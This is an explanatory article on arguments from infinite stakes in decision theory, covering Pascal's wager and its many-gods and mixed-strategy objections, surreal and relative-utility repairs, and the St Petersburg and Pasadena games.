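# Arguments from infinite stakes and all-powerful agents, and why they can prove almost anything

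## Expected utility, infinity and arguments that prove too much

An argument from infinite stakes argues for or against an act because the act has some chance, however small, of bringing an unlimited reward or harm. The most famous is Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century case for believing in God because of what a believer stands to gain. Related arguments suppose an agent that can do anything, such as an infallible predictor or a machine of unlimited ability. The usual objection is that the same steps support the opposite act equally well if a different god, predictor or machine is substituted. Defenders reply that each step seems plausible by itself, and that rejecting any of them means giving up a principle that works well elsewhere. Judging between the two sides requires a few ideas from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will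 bring about.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists measure the value of an outcome with a number, its utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The standard rule of rational choice is to perform the act with the highest expected utility.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, which is worth 0, and otherwise stays dry and unencumbered, which is worth 10.

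- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving the umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take it. But if the three outcomes keep the same order and are instead worth 4 (dry and encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (dry and free), leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter, so one very large number can determine a decision. Suppose that, with the original figures, leaving the umbrella also brings a one-in-a-million chance of a bonus worth 10 million. The bonus raises the expected utility of leaving by 10, to 14, and the weather hardly matters any more.

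### Credences and priors

The figure of 0.6 is the walker's credence in rain. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a claim. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns to hypotheses before considering the evidence in question. The prior for rain soon stops mattering, because forecasts and clouds give the walker evidence that changes the credence. There is very little evidence about a hidden god or an unheard-of threat, so a person's credence in either depends mostly on the prior.

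Where should a prior come from? Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed one that depends on the lengths of computer programs. Treat each hypothesis as a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and treat the evidence as a string of symbols, x, that the right program must print. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the prior probability of x is

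$$P(x) = \sum_{p:U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum runs over every program p whose output on the machine U starts with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A program of 10 bits contributes 1/1,024 and a program of 20 bits about one millionth. Equivalently, as *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, puts it, P(x) is the chance that the machine prints x when somebody feeds it a random program.

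This is a universal prior, which gives some positive probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express. Simpler hypotheses get more probability, but every hypothesis that fits the data keeps some. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that computable hypotheses cover essentially any conceivable natural environment.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out two well-known difficulties. The weights depend on which universal machine one picks, and no computer can calculate them exactly. Priors from different machines converge as data accumulate, and computable approximations exist, but the approximations do not always converge with one another. For arguments about tiny chances, it matters more that none of the weights is zero, so a person who reasons this way must give some credence to any threat that a program can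 describe, however strange.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

A utility scale is bounded if it has both an upper and a lower limit, and unbounded if it lacks either. If each happy year of life adds one unit of utility, the scale has no upper limit. If n happy years are instead worth 100 × n/(n + 50) units, then 50 years are worth 50, 950 years are worth 95, and no number of years is worth 100. Each outcome has a finite value on both scales.

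Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that extra money matters less to the rich, which explains why a pauper, unlike a rich man, might sensibly refuse to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. This idea is easy to confuse with boundedness, but a quantity can grow more and more slowly and still pass every ceiling, as a logarithm does.

Writers differ on which utility scale is standard. Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2020) says that orthodox decision theory assumes bounded utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), gives a weaker condition, that every utility is a real number, which excludes infinite values but leaves open whether the finite ones have a limit. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that anyone who adopts a bound can no longer hold that an additional happy life adds the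 same value however many others there are.

### The arithmetic of infinity

If an outcome has infinite value, the simplest way to include it in an expected utility calculation is to add ∞ and −∞ to the real numbers and extend the usual operations to them. Each of the resulting rules removes a difference between acts that seems to matter.

- Any positive probability times infinity is infinity. A 90 per cent chance of an infinite prize therefore has the same expected utility as one chance in a billion of it.
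- Infinity plus a finite amount is infinity. Chen and Rubio imagine coin tosses that all pay ∞ on heads and pay 10,000, nothing or −10,000 on tails; all have expectation ∞, though the first is plainly the best.
- Infinity minus infinity is undefined. A 90 per cent chance of infinite gain with a 10 per cent chance of infinite loss has no expected utility, and neither has the same gamble with the chances reversed.

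Defining ∞ − ∞ as 0 leads to a contradiction. Because ∞ + 1 equals ∞, subtracting ∞ from both would make 1 equal to 0. Any other finite value fails in the same way.

When expected utilities are undefined, ordinary considerations also stop affecting which option the standard rule favours. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes two options that each carry a 45 per cent chance of infinite loss and a 45 per cent chance of infinite gain. In the remaining 10 per cent, one option pays 10 and the other pays 11. The option that pays 11 is never worse and sometimes better, but the standard rule does not favour it because neither option has an expected utility.

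Under these rules, an infinite payoff drops out of the calculation only if its probability is exactly zero, since by convention zero times infinity is zero. The universal prior gives a positive probability to every hypothesis a program can express, so it never allows this for those hypotheses.

In some richer number systems, half of an infinite quantity is less than the whole, and adding 1 to an infinite quantity makes it larger. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, and Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers. Both systems contain many infinities of different sizes. Ord, Chen and Rubio attribute the ties above to having only one symbol for positive infinity, not to infinite value itself. The ties still arise for anyone who argues with plain ∞.

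### Three assumptions that people run together

Limitless stakes can enter an argument in quite different ways, and a repair that works for one may do nothing for another.

Pascal's wager assumes that a single outcome has infinite value. This assumption conflicts with one of the main defences of maximising expected utility, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). The theorem derives the rule from conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Continuity, one of the conditions, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A has infinite value, B has a value of 5 and C has a value of 0. A lottery between A and C has infinite value if there is any positive chance of A and a value of 0 if there is none, so no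 such lottery is exactly as good as B. A person who believes in infinitely valuable outcomes therefore needs some other reason to maximise expected utility.

In other arguments, every outcome is finite but the expectation is infinite or undefined. This requires unbounded utility and infinitely many possible outcomes. For example, the St Petersburg game is a coin-tossing game that offers ever larger prizes at ever smaller probabilities. Its expected winnings are infinite, although every prize is finite.

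Infinite utility and unbounded utility are different, and a person's utilities can have either property without the other. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* illustrates this with Robert Aumann's argument against unbounded utility. Aumann observed that if utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. He thought this was absurd. The argument doesn't apply to somebody who gives a long and happy life infinite utility and holds that nothing is better, because then no such prize exists.

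The remaining assumption is that there is no limit on what an agent can do, know or promise. This need not involve large numbers, since an infallible predictor might hand out only ordinary sums of money. Such an agent can attach any consequence to any act. If it can reward people for praying, it can equally well reward them for not praying, and the description of its powers gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

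Restricting utilities to real numbers rules out infinite outcomes, but the St Petersburg game can still have infinite expected utility. Bounding utilities above and below prevents this too. Under either restriction, an all-powerful agent could still attach the best or worst outcome on the scale to any act.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when its form would equally establish conclusions that are false or that contradict its own. We can test for this by replacing one term in the argument, keeping its form, and checking whether the new conclusion is false or contradicts the original.

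Suppose a stallholder selling a copper ring for a dollar says there is some chance that a spirit gives endless happiness to everyone who wears copper. Any chance of endless happiness is worth more than a dollar, so a sensible customer buys the ring and wears it. But there is also some chance that a spirit gives endless happiness to everyone who refuses copper. That chance is worth more than any pleasure the ring might bring, so by the same reasoning a sensible customer leaves it on the stall.

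The stallholder can reply that the two spirits may not be equally likely. Perhaps there is an old local tradition about wearing copper and none about refusing it. This would be a good answer if the prizes were finite. If each spirit gives a reward worth a million, and the credences are one in a thousand for the first and one in a million for the second, then wearing the ring has an expected value of 1,000 and refusing it has an expected value of 1. With endless happiness and ordinary infinite arithmetic, the answer fails because both expected values are ∞. Appealing to simplicity doesn't help either. A program for the second spirit might be three bits longer than a program for the first, which would give it one eighth of the first spirit's weight in the universal prior, but one eighth of infinity is still infinity. If the spirits also give endless misery to those who disobey them, both acts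 have an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so expected utility can't rank them.

The test also works on arguments without infinities. In Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), Scott Alexander applies it to the argument that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, nobody can disbelieve in Bigfoot. One of his readers objected that people can examine alleged Bigfoot footprints and hair samples, and that nothing comparable applies to God. Whether or not that difference holds up, the objection is the right kind of reply. The test has force only if the new argument has the same form as the original and equally well-supported premises, so a defender can always try to show that it doesn't.

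The stallholder's argument differs from the logical rule that a contradiction entails everything. Under that rule, from "it is raining and it is not raining" one may infer that it is raining, hence that either it is raining or the moon is cheese, and hence, since it is not raining, that the moon is cheese. The stallholder's premises may be consistent, and they do not imply unrelated claims such as the one about the moon. They support wearing copper, a twin argument supports refusing it, and the conflict appears only when someone accepts both. The charge that such arguments can prove almost anything means that these twins are easy to build.

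Failing the test shows that an argument is flawed but doesn't identify the flaw. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* illustrates this with Anselm's ontological argument, which holds that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist because existing is greater than not existing. The monk Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Either a premise is false, then, or the form of the reasoning is invalid. Mizrahi adds a milder reading, on which the premises give the conclusion some support but don't settle it.

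The copper ring argument can be read in all three ways. A premise may be false, because the right credence in the spirit is zero or endless happiness has only finite value. The chance of a reward may be a real reason to wear the ring, but one that the rival spirit cancels. Or the premises may be true and the last step may not follow. Wearing the ring may well be worth more than a dollar, but that is no reason to wear it if refusing it is worth just as much.

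## Pascal's wager: infinite reward and rival gods

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and philosopher, set out the wager in notes that editors published after his death as the *Pensées*. He held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, that everyone still has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, and that the possible rewards make living as if God exists the better bet.

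Pascal's notes are untidy, so every clear version of the argument is partly a reconstruction. The standard one appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) takes "wagering for God" to mean adopting the practices of a religious life, which foster belief, and keeping them up until death. On this reading, anyone who doesn't start these practices is wagering against God.

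### The argument line by line

Pascal begins by suggesting that a believer who turns out to be wrong has lost nothing. An imagined opponent objects that he may be staking too much, since a religious life takes time and means giving up worldly pleasures. Pascal answers with a gamble at even odds in which the stake is one life. If the prize is two lives, the gamble is worth ½ × 2 = 1 life, which equals the stake. If the prize is three lives, it is worth 1.5 lives and a sensible person plays. Pascal's prize is an eternity of happiness, so the gamble is worth taking even at worse odds.

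The full argument uses this table, where p is the bettor's credence that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

It has three premises.

- The payoff premise: the table is correct, so salvation has infinite utility and the other outcomes have finite utility.
- The credence premise: rationality requires p to be greater than zero.
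- The choice premise: rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

The conclusion follows in six lines.

1. The expected utility of wagering for God is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁.
2. By the credence premise p is positive, so p × ∞ = ∞.
3. The other term is finite, and infinity plus a finite amount is infinity. Wagering for God therefore has an expected utility of ∞.
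4. The expected utility of wagering against God is p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite.
5. Infinity is greater than any finite number, so wagering for God has the higher expected utility.
6. By the choice premise, rationality requires wagering for God.

From line 2 onward, the size of p doesn't matter. Someone who thinks the chance that God exists is one in a billion gets the same answer as someone who thinks it is even. The answer is also the same if God helps people to wager for him, so that his existence and their choice are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that the expectation of wagering for God is still infinite and the expectation of not doing so is still finite.

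A strict atheist can stop the argument at line 2 by setting p to exactly zero. A person could also assign p no value, not even zero, and Pascal gives this some support when he says that reason can decide nothing here. Both replies challenge the assumption that a reasonable person must have a positive credence in God. The objections below apply even to people who have one.

### Rival gods

Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Pascal's table has one column for the Catholic God and one for everything else, and the second column includes other gods who might also offer infinite rewards. The philosopher J. L. Mackie listed the Anabaptists, the Mormons, Sunni Muslims and the worshippers of Kali and of Odin as groups that might have the one true path to salvation. James Cargile showed that the candidates need not come from actual religions. He imagined, for every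 real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else, which gives at least as many candidate gods as there are real numbers.

Any of these gods can replace Pascal's in the six lines above. Now suppose a person considers two of them together. God A and god B each give infinite happiness to their own followers and nothing special to anyone else. A religious life is worth 8 and a secular life is worth 10.

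| | A exists (0.09) | B exists (0.01) | Neither exists (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for A | ∞ | 8 | 8 | ∞ |
| Wager for B | 8 | ∞ | 8 | ∞ |
| Wager for neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A is nine times as likely as B, but the two wagers tie. The table still favours religion over unbelief, so rival gods of this kind only prevent us from using the argument to choose which god to follow. To make unbelief tie too, the critic needs a god who rewards it. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) discusses such gods. It also discusses a hypothesis from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, which Bartha calls "X-theology", on which atheists go to heaven and theists go to hell whether or not God exists. If either hypothesis has a positive credence, all three rows have an expected utility of ∞. A forgiving God who saves everybody has the same effect, even without rivals.

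Adding punishments makes the problem worse. Suppose A and B each send everyone but their own followers to endless misery, worth −∞. Wagering for A then has an expected utility of 0.09 × ∞ + 0.01 × (−∞) plus a finite amount. This is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and the expected utility of wagering for B is undefined for the same reason. Wagering for neither has an expected utility of −∞. The standard rule can't rank it below the other two, because their expected utilities are undefined, even though it seems the worst choice, since it guarantees damnation if either god exists.

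As Bartha observes, the simple wager works only if every rival source of infinite reward has a credence of exactly zero. James Franklin argues that this was roughly true of Pascal's intended readers, because men of the world in the Paris of 1660 saw Catholicism and atheism as the only live possibilities. Paul Saka replies that those men knew about Judaism, Islam, ancient paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily see that people might think up more. Even if Franklin is right about 1660, his defence only helps the argument with readers who share those credences. A reader who gives Islam a one-in-a-million chance of being true still faces a tie between infinite expected rewards.

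### Tossing a coin for God

The many-gods objection is that Pascal's decision table is wrong. Another objection is that his conclusion does not follow even if all three of his premises are true. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made early versions of this second objection in the 1980s, and Hájek developed it furthest.

A mixed strategy lets a chance device decide which act to perform. For example, someone could toss a fair coin, wager for God if it lands heads, and wager against God if it lands tails. The expected utility of this plan is ½ × ∞ plus half of something finite, which is ∞, the same as wagering for God outright. A die or a lottery ticket would work too, since any positive probability of wagering for God gives the same result.

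The person doesn't need a chance device either. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger might still become religious later. Hájek adds that even a devil worshipper should allow some chance of ending up as a believer. The table below uses a one-in-a-thousand credence in God and compares an infinite prize with a finite prize of one trillion. It leaves out worldly payoffs for simplicity, and the figure for the hamburger is invented.

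| Act | Chance of coming to wager for God | Chance of salvation | Expected utility, finite prize | Expected utility, infinite prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | ∞ |
| Toss a coin | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 500,000,000 | ∞ |
| Wager only if a lottery ticket wins | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | ∞ |
| Have a hamburger | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 100 | ∞ |

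The acts rank in the order Pascal would want when the prize is finite, but they all tie when it is infinite, for the same reason that p dropped out at line 2. Pascal needs multiplication by infinity to eliminate differences in the credence that God exists, but it also eliminates differences in the chance that a person will come to wager for God.

One could object that Pascal's table was missing some rows, which would make the payoff premise false but leave the reasoning valid. Hájek answers that decision theorists normally list only the pure acts and take mixtures for granted. He adds that it may not matter much which diagnosis is right, because the argument fails either way.

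Pascal's followers can't easily deny that every act carries some chance of later belief. A natural defence of the credence premise is that a reasonable person gives a positive probability to anything that isn't a contradiction. It isn't a contradiction that someone who eats a hamburger later comes to believe in God, so on this principle a reasonable person gives that a positive probability too.

The problem also affects people who reject the wager. Suppose someone gives Pascal's premises only a one-in-a-million chance of all being true. One millionth of infinity is still infinity, so every act with infinite expected utility for Pascal also has it for this person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge". If the person also gives some probability to a source of infinite harm, the expected utilities become undefined instead. Hájek concludes that something must be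 wrong with decision theory or with using ∞ in it, since deciding what to do is clearly not a waste of time.

### Rolling the die again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, argues that the chance devices still lead to belief. Suppose an atheist decides to believe in God if a die lands on 1, and it lands on something else. The atheist now faces the same decision as before, so if it made sense to roll the die the first time, it makes sense to roll it again. With a die that has any finite number of sides, the probability of eventually rolling a 1 is 1. Since the atheist can foresee this, Monton says, it is sensible to skip the rolling and believe.

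Robertson replied in 2012 that the atheist can use bigger and bigger dice. Let the first die have 4 sides, the second 9, the third 16 and so on, so that roll number n uses a die with (n + 1)² sides. Each roll has infinite expected utility when the atheist makes it. The probability of getting through the first N rolls without a 1 is

$$\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{15}{16}\times\cdots\times\left(1-\frac{1}{(N+1)^2}\right)=\frac{N+2}{2(N+1)}$$

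which is 3/4 after one roll, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. It never falls below 1/2. An atheist who follows this plan forever therefore has an even chance of never believing.

Easwaran and Monton replied in the same year that the whole infinite sequence could fit into a short stretch of time, after which the atheist would have to decide again. They proved that someone who follows a mixed strategy at uncountably many moments, with a positive chance of wagering for God at each, will wager for God at some point with probability 1. No one can roll dice that many times, but Easwaran and Monton think people should do what an idealised version of themselves would end up doing. It is not obvious why a person with finitely many rolls should copy someone with uncountably many.

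Hájek had anticipated the basic move in a note, saying that a person who loses the toss still has infinite expectation whatever they do next. Monton thinks this is a mistake, because a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw but nothing once it has lost. He is right about the lost toss, but this doesn't show that the atheist's next act has finite expectation, because the atheist may still come to believe without trying. Most atheists probably have some chance of doing so. Monton accepts the point for anyone who has such a chance, and says that his argument gives them no reason to try to believe.

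He also raises a problem that doesn't involve dice. An atheist could decide to go on as before for 50 years and then believe. Since there is some chance of living that long, the plan has infinite expected utility, and there is no losing roll to change that.

### Repairs that make probability matter

Someone offered a choice between a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance would take the 99 per cent. The obvious repair is a rule that matches this preference. George Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities are infinite, a person should choose the act most likely to win the prize. This rule ranks wagering outright above tossing a coin to decide, and god A, the more probable god, above god B.

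Hájek finds the principle plausible but notes that Pascal never uses it, so adding it creates a new argument rather than rescuing Pascal's. The principle is already part of ordinary decision theory for finite prizes, but Bartha worries that extending it to infinite prizes is ad hoc unless it follows from a general account of preferences. It also covers only cases where the prizes are the same, so it can't guide our choice if the less likely god offers more or if some of the gods punish people.

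#### Surreal numbers

Another option is to replace ∞ with an infinite number from one of the richer systems. John Conway's surreal numbers include ω, which is larger than every whole number, and they keep ω/2, ω and ω + 1 distinct. The hyperreal numbers, which Ord uses, would serve equally well here. If salvation is worth ω, the two-god table without punishments gives

- wager for A: 0.09ω + 7.28
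- wager for B: 0.01ω + 7.92
- wager for neither: 10

Wagering for A is now the best of the three. Tossing a coin between A and neither is worth 0.045ω + 8.64, which is less than wagering for A outright. So this one change answers both objections, and the rule is still to maximise expected utility.

Bartha points out that this rule needs a new justification, because the usual theorem behind it doesn't allow infinite values. Chen and Rubio later proved a version of the theorem for surreal utilities. They also showed that their theory satisfies dominance, the principle that replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better.

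But this repair conflicts with Pascal's view that a person who wins the wager gains everything, and that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it. If salvation is worth ω, then a reward of ω + 1 would be better, and ω² would be infinitely better. Hájek argues that Pascal needs a value that nothing can increase, but where a 50% chance of getting it is worth half as much. The symbol ∞ has only the first property and ω has only the second. Hájek tries three other substitutes, including a very large finite reward and a separate scale of "heavenly" value that takes priority over earthly value. All three make the argument valid, but they also allow for something better than salvation.

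Besides being a problem for Pascal's theology, this brings back the many-gods objection. Suppose god A offers ω and god B offers ω². Even if the credence in B is one in a billion, wagering for B is worth a billionth of ω², which is infinitely more than the 0.09ω from wagering for A. The larger reward makes the less likely god the better bet, and somebody can always describe a third god who offers ω³.

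Surreal numbers also allow infinitesimal credences, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Someone who spreads belief evenly over infinitely many gods might give each a credence of 1/ω. Multiplying that by a reward of ω gives 1, so wagering for any one of these gods has only finite expected value and may well not be worth the trouble. Pascal seems to have anticipated this, since he says there must be only "a finite number of chances of loss". But he would have to explain why a reasonable person can't have an infinitesimal credence, which is harder than ruling out a credence of zero.

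#### Relative utilities

Bartha avoids giving salvation any number of its own. He compares outcomes by ratio. Choose a base-point Z that is no better than any outcome under consideration. When all the values are finite, the utility of A relative to B is

$$U(A,B;Z)=\frac{u(A)-u(Z)}{u(B)-u(Z)}$$

where u is an ordinary utility. If A, B and Z are worth 30, 10 and 0, then A is worth 3 relative to B. When A is infinitely better than B, Bartha defines the ratio through preferences. It is infinite if any chance of A, with Z as the alternative, is at least as good as having B for certain.

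His rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. In Pascal's wager the best outcome is salvation, so it has a relative value of 1 and every earthly outcome has a relative value of 0. Wagering for God is then worth p, tossing a coin is worth p/2 (if we ignore the chance of believing anyway) and wagering against God is worth 0. In the two-god table the three rows are worth 0.09, 0.01 and 0.

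This also works when both gods punish outsiders, where ordinary arithmetic gave ∞ − ∞. Bartha takes damnation as the base-point and suggests, as a matter of prudence, that no one would risk hell to turn an earthly life into a heavenly one. If so, damnation counts as 0 and everything short of it counts as 1. Wagering for A avoids hell unless B exists, so it is worth 0.99. Wagering for B is worth 0.91, and wagering for neither is worth 0.90. People who would accept some risk of hell for a chance of heaven can reject the suggestion. For them the three wagers are worth 0.09, 0.01 and 0, as before, so wagering for A still ranks first.

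Bartha thinks his method escapes Hájek's dilemma because it can treat salvation as the best possible outcome without placing it on a scale that continues above it. The method keeps most of the standard conditions on preferences but gives up continuity, which infinite value already rules out.

However, the method has some odd results. Suppose god A damns everyone but his own followers, while god B rewards his followers and harms nobody. If we accept Bartha's suggestion about hell, wagering for A is certain to avoid damnation and is worth 1. Wagering for B is worth slightly less than 1 if we give A any positive credence, even one in a billion. Bartha sums up this result as "Nice gods finish last!" The relative probability of the two gods doesn't affect the ranking, so a critic could invent a vengeful god to beat any kindly one.

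A more basic problem is that, on Bartha's definition, calling salvation infinitely better than earthly goods already means that one would give up any earthly good for any chance of it. Pascal wanted to derive that preference from the size of the prize. Bartha accepts that his version of the argument has no force for someone who lacks the preference.

### Which god is likelier?

When the gods offer the same reward and threaten the same punishment, these repairs all lead to betting on the likeliest god. The wager then depends on evidence about religion, and Pascal had hoped to do without such evidence.

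Defenders of the wager have offered reasons to favor some gods over others. Jeff Jordan dismisses the stranger inventions because they have no tradition behind them. William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. They argue that the idea of an absolutely perfect being settles all of God's other traditional attributes at once, whereas a description of a lesser god leaves many details to fill in. These arguments are reasonable against Cargile's number-loving gods, but they help less in choosing between Christianity and Islam, since both have long traditions and both describe God as perfect.

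The same calculation can also recommend atheism, for example if someone's evidence gives them a credence of 0.1 in a god who rewards honest atheists and 0.09 in god A. Bartha accepts this and says that people with different credences may reasonably make different wagers. But the argument then no longer shows that every rational person with a positive credence in God must wager for him.

### Why rival gods rarely cancel

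Critics often say that for every god who rewards an act there is another who punishes it, so the two cancel and a person can ignore both. Defenders reply that the two cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. They can say the same about any pair of rival threats or promises, including those of the imagined future AI in Roko's basilisk.

Let p be the credence that an act brings an infinite reward ω, and q the credence that refusing to act brings the same reward. The advantage of acting is (p − q)ω plus a finite amount, so any difference between p and q, however small, outweighs all finite considerations, which matter only if p and q are exactly equal. Exact equality may be reasonable for two of Cargile's gods who differ only in their favourite number. But having no idea which of two gods is likelier is not a reason to think they are equally likely, and for most pairs equality would be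 a coincidence, because one god will usually have a slightly longer tradition or a slightly simpler description.

So the reply succeeds against the claim that rival gods always cancel. The problem is that any difference between p and q, however small, can then settle the decision. Suppose p is 0.0100000001 and q is 0.01, and the religious life costs 2 units of happiness. If the reward is worth a million units, the difference in credence is worth 0.0001 units, far less than the cost. The reward would have to exceed 20 billion units to change the decision. With a reward of ω, the difference outweighs any finite cost.

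Nobody's evidence about gods is precise to ten decimal places. A person who reads one more book of theology might lower p to 0.0099999999, and would then have to give up the religious life with the same urgency. The universal prior doesn't settle this, because changing the universal machine can reverse which of two hypotheses is more probable. Small errors like these matter little when the stakes are finite, because picking the worse of two nearly equal options loses little. Nearly equal credences give no such protection when the stakes are infinite.

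## The Pasadena game and infinite worlds: sums that depend on the order of counting

Unlike Pascal's wager, some gambles have only finite outcomes but still lack a finite expected utility. For some, the expected utility is infinite. For others, the sum depends on the order of the terms, and the same problem arises in adding up the welfare of infinitely many people.

### The St Petersburg game

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads for the first time. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The chances of winning $2, $4 and $8 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on, so the expected winnings are

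$$\frac12\cdot 2+\frac14\cdot 4+\frac18\cdot 8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots=\infty$$

A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any finite price for one game. But three times out of four the game pays $4 or less.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 using a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728 by using a coin. Cramer suggested that beyond some very large sum, more money makes no difference to a sensible person. He also tried assuming that the value of money grows like its square root, which made his version of the game, with prizes half as large, worth about 2.9 coins.

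Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, used a logarithm instead in 1738. If we ignore what the player already owns, the expected utility of the game is then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\ln(2^n)}{2^n}=\ln 2\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{n}{2^n}=2\ln 2=\ln 4$$

so playing is exactly as good as receiving $4. Bernoulli applied the logarithm to the player's total wealth, which makes the right price higher for the rich. Someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11, and a millionaire about $21.

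Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the game pays e raised to the power 2ⁿ dollars, the logarithm of each prize is 2ⁿ, so the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The first four prizes are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. Menger's method works on any utility scale without an upper limit, because there is always a prize good enough to make up for its low probability. It doesn't work against Cramer's ceiling, an early form of bounded utility.

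The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is lying, since nobody has an unlimited bank. If the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars (about a billion), the game is worth only $31. This is a good reason not to pay much at a real casino. But Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that, as in Pascal's wager, the expected utility is still infinite for anyone who gives the promise a probability above zero.

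It is odd for a ticket to be worth more than every prize it could win. Someone who traded an infinitely valuable possession for a ticket would certainly regret it. But any finite price seems too low. A shortened game that stops after 10 tosses, and pays nothing if no heads has come up, is worth 10. One that stops after 1,000 tosses is worth 1,000. The full game pays at least as much as each of these however the coin lands, so Hájek and Harris Nover conclude that a person should be willing to pay any finite amount for it. Paul Christiano's proofs about St Petersburg lotteries also rely on comparisons between lotteries of this kind.

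### One game with many totals

Nover and Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations* (2004). The coin tossing is the same, but if heads first comes on toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n units when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
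| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |

Adding the last column from the top gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …. To find the total, start from the geometric series

$$\frac{1}{1+x}=1-x+x^2-x^3+\cdots$$

and integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side gives ln 2, and the right side gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. The total is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, and it looks as if a player should pay up to 0.69 units for a game.

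Now take the same terms in a different order, with one gain followed by two losses:

$$1-\frac12-\frac14+\frac13-\frac16-\frac18+\frac15-\frac1{10}-\frac1{12}+\cdots$$

Every term from the original series appears exactly once. Subtract from each gain the loss that comes straight after it. This turns 1 − 1/2 into 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 into 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 into 1/10, which leaves

$$\frac12-\frac14+\frac16-\frac18+\frac1{10}-\frac1{12}+\cdots=\frac12\left(1-\frac12+\frac13-\frac14+\cdots\right)=\frac12\ln 2$$

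The game now appears to be worth only about 0.35.

Bernhard Riemann's rearrangement theorem applies to any series that has a finite total but would add up to infinity if its negative terms were made positive. Reordering the terms of such a series can make it add up to any number, or to ∞ or −∞.

To make the Pasadena terms add up to 1.5, you can add gains until the total passes 1.5, which takes 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or about 1.53. You then subtract losses until the total drops below 1.5, which takes only the 1/2, and repeat the two steps. There are always enough gains left to pass 1.5 again, because the gains add up to infinity, and the same is true of the losses. Since the terms shrink toward zero, so do the overshoots, and the total settles at 1.5. To reach ∞, you can add gains until the total passes 1, subtract one loss, add gains until it passes 2, subtract another loss, and keep going. Ordinary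 gambles don't have this problem, because the sizes of their terms have a finite total, and in that case every order gives the same answer.

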